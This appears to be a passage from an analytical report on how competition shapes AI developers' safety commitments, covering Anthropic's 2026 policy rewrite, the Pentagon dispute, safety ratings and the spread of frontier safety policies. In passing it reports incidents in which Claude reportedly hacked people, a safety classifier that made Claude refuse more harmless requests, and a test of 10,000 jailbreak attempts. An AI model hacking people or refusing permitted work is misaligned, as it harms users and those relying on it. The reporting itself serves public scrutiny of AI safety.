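Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health assistants, and on a product that prepared daily briefings for users. It released a new model, GPT-5.2, on December 11.

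Few cases have such a clear trigger, and the memo leaves little doubt that it prompted OpenAI's response. But the projects OpenAI is known to have postponed were commercial, and the improvements Altman asked for included speed and reliability. The reports on the memo do not show that OpenAI tested less, though a company in a hurry may well do so.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made the firmest promises about what it would do if safety work fell behind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon needed ASL-3 safeguards. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic said that if it could not provide the required safeguards, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed,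 it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was a risk of theft, delete it. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards in the first group. The second group includes security strong enough to protect models from well-funded government hackers. Anthropic no longer promises to reach that standard alone, or to pause if it can't.

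In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out another way Anthropic loosened its policy. Previously, once a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy drops this requirement. Its threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

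Anthropic also added new duties. It must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It must also publish safety goals and grade itself on them, though it calls these goals "not hard commitments".

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, likewise told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports the remark.

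However, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a rival's carelessness puts it at a disadvantage, "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because of what it expected competitors to do, and such expectations can be enough to start a race to the bottom.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, emphasises a different reason. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct flaws in the original design. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds at which the old policy required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

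He also thought that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If reaching a threshold means a long and costly pause, the people who assess a model have a reason to conclude that it falls short. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work. That should make its risk assessments more honest, but an alarming assessment will also have less effect on what the company does.

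Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade governments to act. The company introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after much further research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that if a developer paused during such uncertainty, most people would probably think it was crying wolf. He accepts that a pause to raise the alarm might be the best option in some future situation.

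His account makes it unlikely that one rival's launch, or any event of early 2026, caused the rewrite, but it does not rule out competition as a factor. He objects to a long pause mainly because others would not join it, and he writes that he might favour one if they would. He also writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, although the policy he led presents its central change as a response to one.

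### How critics read the change

Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, described Anthropic as loosening its main safety principle "in response to competition". Many critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the reason for it. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this, and that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

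A third commenter pointed out that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to become billionaires when Anthropic listed its shares. A pause could have reduced the value of those shares, so both men had a financial reason to find the case against pausing convincing. That is a good reason to check their argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he had never believed in the policy and so did not feel betrayed, according to the discussion under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz wrote in the same piece that openly breaking a commitment was better than quietly breaking it later, just before a release. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice, and they valued the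 new reports. They still worried mainly that Anthropic would become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

Whether this counts as cutting safety work depends on whether one counts promises as well as existing safeguards. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but it weakened its promises about more dangerous models. Later in 2026 it held back Mythos, a model skilled at exploiting software flaws, even though the rewritten policy had no threshold for hacking. The company could still be cautious without a rule requiring it, but a voluntary delay is easier to abandon than a promised one, and outsiders can't predict it from the policy.

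### How Anthropic's caution depends on its lead

Anthropic's new policy also makes its willingness to wait depend on its position in the race. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that reaches the threshold for automated research, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, and it ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

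If competitors have such models, or soon will, and all of them can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay if necessary. It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if the cost would be comparable or lower, but it doesn't promise to delay while it does so.

No promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, though that may be when a delay is needed most. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the winner takes the fewest precautions when its lead is smallest. With followers only a few months behind, Anthropic might also struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else would soon catch up. Under its policy, Anthropic no longer has to wait if a rival closes the gap. This policy is the most direct written link between a rival's progress and a developer's caution,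 although it concerns a situation that had not occurred when Anthropic wrote it.

Anthropic softened this in April 2026. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes an added statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises do not cover. Another revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of Anthropic's board, the right to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic now promises to show the complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with ordinary clearance. It cited the sensitivity of the information and its own growth.

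The idea of an exception for careless rivals was not new in 2026. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's exception widened between 2023 and 2024, and the later policies continue the story:

| Policy | What has to happen | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe | It may loosen its restrictions |
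| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and urge the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards, within the limits described above |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant rivals are careful | It must delay until its own precautions are strong enough |

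Anthropic's safety precautions depend on what its competitors do, but the default changed in 2026. Before then, it started from strict promises and needed evidence that a rival was reckless before it could relax them. It now starts from looser promises and has to tighten them only if there is evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful.

The policies should at least make future cases easier to study. OpenAI must announce any use of its exception. If Anthropic believes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to what its competitors are doing, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. Anthropic's board and trust must also approve the report.

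### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same week as the rewrite, Anthropic was refusing, despite a demand from the US Defense Department, to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols*, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to cancel the company's contracts, label it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force it to build what the military wanted.

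The argument about surveillance was partly about what the law already allows. *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) explains that the American government can legally acquire huge amounts of data on people's movements, web browsing and purchases. AI can turn this data into detailed portraits of individuals, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out something close to mass surveillance. Anthropic asked for contract language against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused.

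When Anthropic did not give way by the deadline, the department cut its use of Claude and announced that it would label the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that hours later, OpenAI said it had agreed to provide models for the department's classified networks. The formal declaration against Anthropic followed on March 5, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

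If Anthropic refused in order to keep frontier AI out of such work, the speed of OpenAI's deal suggests that the refusal achieved little. But OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, and if its contract really prevents the same uses, Anthropic's limits still apply with OpenAI as the supplier. Critics say the contract leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Whether the limits hold depends on how the department applies the contract's wording, which outsiders can hardly observe.

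The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two organisations are unlikely to agree on a contract for classified networks within hours, so the talks had presumably begun earlier. OpenAI might have become an additional supplier even if Anthropic had stayed, in which case Anthropic's refusal left one fewer supplier than there would otherwise have been.

The refusal caused problems for the department and benefited Anthropic. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards as dispute nears deadline* (2026) reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general, said Claude was already widely used across the government, including in classified settings. Replacing it would therefore take some work. He also called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after the refusal, so some of the public seem to have rewarded Anthropic.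 The jump in downloads may not last, though, and some of it would have come from people who had merely read about Claude in the news.

Shanahan had been on the Pentagon's side of a similar conflict in 2018, when he led Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. After its employees protested, Google declined to renew its contract and pledged not to use AI in weapons. The project continued with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the pledge, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

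The Pentagon dispute is consistent with Gan's result that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, since rivals can replace much of what a careful developer withholds. But the main pressure on Anthropic came from a powerful customer rather than a successful rival. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) mentions pressure from both that week, when OpenAI and Anthropic were also racing to launch new business tools.

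Within a few days, Anthropic gave up its pause commitment but kept its limits on military use. One possible reason is that the two decisions carried different risks. By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic risked losing government contracts and business from companies that supply the military, while by pausing for a long time it could have lost its place at the front of the industry. The military limits may also have been more flexible than they seemed. Gizmodo cites a report that the Pentagon asked in December whether it could use Anthropic's model to launch missiles automatically against incoming missiles, and that the company was open to discussing exceptions.

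Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, blames the developers for the pressure they are under. He told Axios that they had spent years obstructing regulation that would have bound them all. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if Anthropic believes only common rules can solve the problem, it should push harder for them.

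### Ratings of safety practices

Individual cases can mislead, because people notice a dramatic memo more than a slow improvement. Ratings offer a more regular measure. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades developers on how they assess risks, govern themselves and share information, among other things. Its first three editions gave the leading developers these overall grades:

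| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

The grades are poor, but they rose in the year when OpenAI reportedly shortened its tests and Google's Gemini 3 put the company under pressure. This is weak evidence against a general race to the bottom, because the graders rely largely on what companies publish and on their answers to a questionnaire. A developer can earn a better grade by describing its work more fully without doing more of it. The institute also revised its questions between editions, so the grades are not strictly comparable.

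If a developer's safety grade rises from C to C+ while its models become more capable and much more dangerous, its safety work may be falling further behind the risks, leaving people less safe than before.

Another non-profit, SaferAI, rates how well developers' policies and practices manage risk, and in July 2025 gave none of them more than 35%. A rating that relies on written policies can fall when a company deletes a promise it would never have kept, yet stay the same when a company ignores a promise that is still in its policy. Anthropic's new reports may help, but Williams and Freund note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. Outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

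### Counting people and computers

Counts of staff and computing power come closer to measuring safety investment, but developers publish few of them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI more capable than people. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received anything close to that amount. The report includes no evidence that a rival's advance caused the shortfall, and OpenAI could have used the computing power for its own products instead.

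Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in the same year that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had left. His count covers only one kind of specialist and leaves out engineers who block dangerous requests or protect models from theft. Moves between teams are also hard to interpret, because a researcher who moves from a safety team to a product team may stop doing safety work or may continue it under a new job title.

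In a rare staffing figure, Anthropic's May 2025 policy put the share of employees it expected to need on security or closely related work to meet the ASL-3 security standard at roughly 5–10%. Security staff also protect trade secrets, which a company would want to do even if it didn't care about public safety. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or money for its new safety goals, which would give outsiders a number to check.

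Even reliable counts would not show how well people use their time. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because it got many departments working towards the same goal. But he worries that it also drew effort towards protecting models from theft and away from many small improvements in ordinary security. By his account, the same number of people could have achieved more or less safety depending on the rules they followed.

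### When spending rises but its share falls

A leader's success can increase safety spending simply by making the company bigger:

safety spending = total revenue × share spent on safety

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026. If, hypothetically, it spent 20% of revenue on safety at the start of that year and 5% at the end, its quarterly safety spending would have roughly tripled, from $280 million to $850 million. Whether the company seemed to be taking safety more or less seriously would then depend on whether one looked at total safety spending or its share of revenue.

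Anthropic's total safety spending has probably grown. Its revenue is about 12 times as high, so the total would have fallen only if the company had cut the share of revenue it spends on safety by more than nine tenths. OpenAI's revenue has also grown considerably, so its safety spending may have risen too, even as its tests became shorter. But neither conclusion is based on published safety budgets, and a company under financial strain could behave differently. We also can't infer from growth in a leader's safety spending what a rival losing customers to it will do.

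Which figure matters more depends on the kind of safety work. The total is the better guide for research such as finding a way to detect when a model is lying. That research costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million, and the developer can use the resulting method on every later model. Testing, however, has to be repeated for each release. If a developer goes from 100 testers and four releases a year to 200 testers and 16 releases, each release gets half as much testing, unless automation makes up the difference. Watching for misuse also takes more work as the number of users grows.

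Safety research can also fall behind capability even as its budget grows. Suppose a developer expects to build a certain kind of model in six years, and at its present pace needs the same six years of safety research to learn how to control it. If success brings in enough money to double the pace of its safety research and quadruple the pace of its capability work, it will have the model in a year and a half but won't be able to control it for three years. For the year and a half in between, it must either wait or run a model it does not know how to control.

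## Whether rivals copy a leader's safety practices

A developer's safety work can protect people who never use its models if other developers copy it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and gives it as a main reason for Anthropic to exist. Rivals have adopted some of Anthropic's practices, but they often had other reasons to do so, and several left out the parts that could burden them most.

### How copying is supposed to work

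*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several ways for good practice to spread. The simplest is publication, since any competitor can use a method that Anthropic publishes for making models safer. Practices also spread through hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always "become much more interested" in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

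Pressure from recruits could be strong, since a company that loses three sought-after researchers over a missing safety policy may decide to write one rather than lose a fourth. But the evidence for this pressure is Amodei's account, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that people who apply to Anthropic want to seem a good cultural fit. They may therefore exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits want. Candidates can also praise only the practices they can see. They can read a published policy before choosing an employer, but can't easily find out how long a company tests its models.

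Customers sometimes discourage safety practices instead. According to Constantin, Amodei says competitors use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in about August 2026, gives another example in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Anthropic had decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no record of what a business customer sends it, but reversed the decision. Such records can help a developer notice misuse, but many businesses don't want anyone else to keep their data. Zarkesh counts the reversal as one of the times a safety policy gave way to competition.

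Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says his strategy, a race to the top, still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less well. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Mowshowitz thinks this concession undermines the case for leading. He says Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Anthropic could promote better safety practices without having the leading models, he argues, it needs a good reason to pursue superintelligence at full speed. He doesn't see one, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence. Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for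 its precedents and sacrifices, but believes it significantly sped up the race by advancing the most capable models itself, pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI, and unwillingly helping Chinese developers that trained their models on Claude's answers.

### The spread of frontier safety policies

Frontier safety policies are the best-documented case of copying. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Developers would commit in advance to strengthen safeguards as their models became more dangerous, and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

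When Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19 of that year, it was the first company to publish such a policy. Others followed at very different speeds:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy, and the British government asks leading developers to outline theirs |
| October 2023 | Six developers respond, days before an AI summit in Britain |
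| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promise policies at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its policy shortly before a summit in Paris |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have policies |

Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy "within a few months", and counts this as a success. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight and Meta 17.

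The other nine companies on the December 2025 list are Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies in March 2026, and wrote that many of them modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Some of the wording is similar. For example, Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's refers to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". But the similarity can't show who copied whom, because both companies have revised their policies several times.

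The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares what the twelve policies contain:

| Element | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
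| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promised safeguards and oversight, but fewer said when they would stop developing or releasing a model. Amazon and xAI set conditions for stopping a release but not for stopping development. Cohere sets neither and has no capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy is one of eight with conditions for stopping development, but two months later the company dropped its promise to pause.

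Even companies that copied the form of the policy often kept the content vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in such a young field, but the paper also found many promises too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

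Companies do not always keep the commitments they publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Yet eleven of the twelve later policies promise such protection. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated two of five published policies as substantially in operation, based on the companies' own reports. It could not determine how far companies had carried out two others.

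### Would the policies have spread without Anthropic?

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came partly from outside Anthropic. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to developers. METR was consulting several parties at the time, so another company might well have adopted such a policy first. Anthropic's distinctive contribution was to show that a company could adopt such a policy and stay competitive, which was probably more persuasive to rivals than a proposal from a non-profit.

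Governments also pushed for the policies from the start. By late September 2023, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a California state senator were already talking publicly about responsible scaling. That month, Donelan asked developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", a slightly different name for the same idea. UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists the six that had responded by October 27: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *On the UK Summit*, credits the summit with getting substantive policies from all the biggest developers, "even Meta".

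The summits explain the later policies better than competition does. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a policy by the Paris summit in February 2025, and more than half of the twelve policies date from that year. G42 of Abu Dhabi and Naver of South Korea also signed, though neither is likely to have been losing many recruits to Anthropic. Google DeepMind published its policy a few days before the Seoul summit. OpenAI's policy is harder to attribute, because it followed both Anthropic's policy and the British request by about three months.

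But some companies did not act on their promises to governments. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by late 2025, including four that joined after the summit. Twelve had published policies, and two more, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that did not deal with severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other six, which had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

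Laws came too late to explain the first policies. Most of the twelve companies had already published theirs when the European Union completed its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 and California enacted its AI safety law, SB 53, that September. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so those developers can no longer legally abandon the practice.

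The companies' policies also helped shape the laws, so the laws are partly a result of copying. Karnofsky has found that lawmakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than something nobody has tried. He also points out that lawmakers adopted little of what the policies contain. The new laws require a company to have a policy, but they don't require ambitious safeguards or say when a company must pause.

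Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI, and perhaps Google DeepMind, to adopt a policy some months earlier, and it gave governments a working model to recommend. Most of the model's spread then came through the summits. Even CA23 (2026), a harsh critic of the company, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

This case is weak evidence about the effect of commercial success, however. In 2023 Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in sales, and it still had less than half of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The spread of the policies therefore supports Amodei's claim that a respected company can influence others without being in the lead, but it can't show that a lead increases that influence. A better test would be whether rivals copy a practice that Anthropic introduced after overtaking OpenAI, such as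 its decision in autumn 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Its regular risk reports date from February 2026, when it was still behind, but rivals could yet copy them. Karnofsky hopes they will, and expects outsiders to compare the reports and embarrass any company whose report is poor. He says the strength of this pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI.

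### Filters for biological-weapons requests

Some safety practices require engineering, so a rival can't adopt them just by publishing a document. One example is a classifier, a separate model that reads what users ask and what the main model answers, and blocks dangerous material. Anthropic described its version, Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. Its researchers wrote rules about which topics were acceptable, used a model to generate many examples of acceptable and unacceptable content, and trained the classifiers on them. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Running Claude with the classifiers took about 24% more computing power, and Claude refused slightly more harmless requests.

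Karnofsky says the researchers prioritized this work largely because of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also had to connect the classifiers to its products, handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get partners that sell Claude to run the same checks. It turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

Anthropic writes that "some companies" have since added similar classifiers, but doesn't name them. OpenAI had released a comparable system a month earlier, in April 2025. Its safety report for o3 and o4-mini describes a monitor that checks conversations for biological and chemical dangers. In July, OpenAI strengthened these defences for ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology. By November, xAI's policy included filters on both requests and answers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk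 Treatment* (2025). Meta's policy mentioned misuse filtering only as one of several measures the company might use.

OpenAI's monitor came out about two and a half months after Anthropic published its method. OpenAI could have borrowed from that method, but the company had used classifiers to detect harmful content since at least 2022 and could easily have built the monitor without Anthropic's help. Both companies had policies requiring stronger safeguards once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and their models approached that point at about the same time. Anthropic more plausibly influenced OpenAI's safeguards indirectly, if its example helped persuade OpenAI to write such a policy.

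Developers that release open-weight models can't effectively copy a leader's use of safety classifiers, even if they want to. A classifier works only while it runs alongside the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one. These developers need to build safety into the model itself, but users can often train that away.

### Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's reply

In October 2026, a leaked draft of a federal AI bill led critics to ask whether Anthropic was still setting an example worth copying. The bill would have overridden a significant part of the states' AI laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). On October 19, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer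 of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the problem.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists Calvin's nine criticisms and summarizes the reply that Amodei posted two days later:

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has agreed to $500 billion of computing deals, lets Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business and began before he called for slower development |
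| It dropped its promise to pause, and wrote a second, weaker policy for legal compliance with no binding rules on models used inside the company | It needs the flexibility |
| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people came from a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and circulated the draft bill | It could have handled these better |

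Amodei also listed nine decisions from the previous year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. The company supported SB 53, put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos, published proposals for regulating AI and refused the Pentagon's terms. It also backed export controls, turned away companies under Chinese control, published long safety reports and committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He argued that these decisions far outweighed Calvin's list.

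Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly and doesn't think any of them was a cynical scheme, though he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic into several of them. But even a costly, sincere decision may not influence anyone. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to, and OpenAI also supplied the Pentagon after Anthropic refused. SB 53 did change what rivals must do, but as a legal obligation it would bind them whatever they thought of Anthropic's example.

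Other companies could also copy some of Calvin's items. If Anthropic can meet its legal duties with a weaker policy than its voluntary one, other companies can write only the weaker policy. The remark about second place conflicts with Amodei's later statement that a race to the top works to some extent for companies that aren't leading.

### What holding back Mythos cost

The delay of Mythos is the clearest recent case of a leader giving up sales for safety. Constantin reports that Anthropic had the first models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners defending against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

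Anthropic's finances show no obvious damage from delaying Mythos. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion at the end of May, before Mythos was on general sale. But it might have grown faster with its best model on the market. Anthropic took in roughly $13 billion from March to June. If Mythos would have raised that by a tenth, the delay cost about $1.3 billion in revenue. The tenth is an assumption that outsiders can't check and Anthropic itself can only estimate.

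In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public, and two months later it released Fable, a version with more safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with people who regard the company's warnings as marketing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is a good way to advertise how powerful it is, but Anthropic could have got that publicity from a delay of a few weeks. The longer delay gave its partners time to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic may have wanted both the publicity and the safer release.

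It is easier to estimate how much of its lead Anthropic gave up by holding back its models. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos in hacking by October, about eight months after Anthropic had its first models of this class. Anthropic had kept those models off general sale for about half of that time.

Competitors have shown little sign of holding back their own models in response. Zhipu fits the idea of a race to the top especially poorly, because it had signed the Seoul commitments but was still one of the six companies without a policy in late 2025. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders extra time, which is a different benefit from persuading a rival to be equally careful.

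### The least careful developer

The main objection to the race to the top is that copying by some developers does not make the others safe. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* again gave Anthropic the best overall grade, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh, even though it had already published a safety policy. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. If Anthropic's success does lead rivals to improve their safety practices, it has not had that effect on all of them.

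One careless developer can undo most of what the others do to prevent deliberate misuse. If five models are equally capable and four refuse to help with an attack, the attacker will look for the fifth and use it. Better filters at the four careful companies would stop people who try only one model, but those are probably the less determined attackers.

Accidents are different because each developer adds its own risk. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.8, or about 35%. If the four careful developers cut their risk to 1% each by copying better practices, the total falls to 23%. Even perfect safety at all four would leave 20%. If the leader's progress also makes the fifth developer hurry, raising its risk from 20% to 35%, the total becomes 38%, which is higher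 than before the copying. Amodei's concession that leading accelerates the field is therefore important, because the added risk could outweigh the benefit of copied safety practices.

Defenders of the strategy can reply that a careless developer is less dangerous while its models are less capable. If the companies with the best models are also the most careful, the most dangerous abilities will first appear in models with strong safeguards. Amodei adds that capable, well-made models are among the best tools for defending against badly made ones, as when Anthropic's partners used Mythos for cyber defence. Both replies depend on careful companies staying ahead for long enough. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use for safety work when it matters most. The example of GLM-5.3 suggests a longer lead, but still only several months.

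Published safety methods can also improve safety at developers that have no interest in setting an example. A company that would never pay to invent a good classifier might use one that somebody else developed, particularly if its business customers asked for it. Copying therefore makes safety cheaper even where it creates no pressure. The company still has to pay to run the classifier and has to deal with annoyed users, though, and a developer competing on leniency has a reason not to use it.

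Few serious supporters think voluntary copying is enough. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. On this view, the careful companies show that a practice is affordable, and governments then require it of everyone else. Governments have begun to do this with written policies, but their power over developers varies. California can require xAI to follow its own safety policy, but it has much less power over DeepSeek, whose models people can download and run almost anywhere.

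## Whether a lead helps or hinders cooperation between developers

Copying spreads practices that a developer is willing to adopt on its own. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, so developers would probably have to agree to slow down together. One company's lead could make that agreement easier or harder to reach.

The hopeful argument is that a leader can slow down and let others catch up a little without falling behind, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The leader also has more standing to propose terms. When a struggling company asks everyone to slow down, its rivals will suspect that it wants time to catch up.

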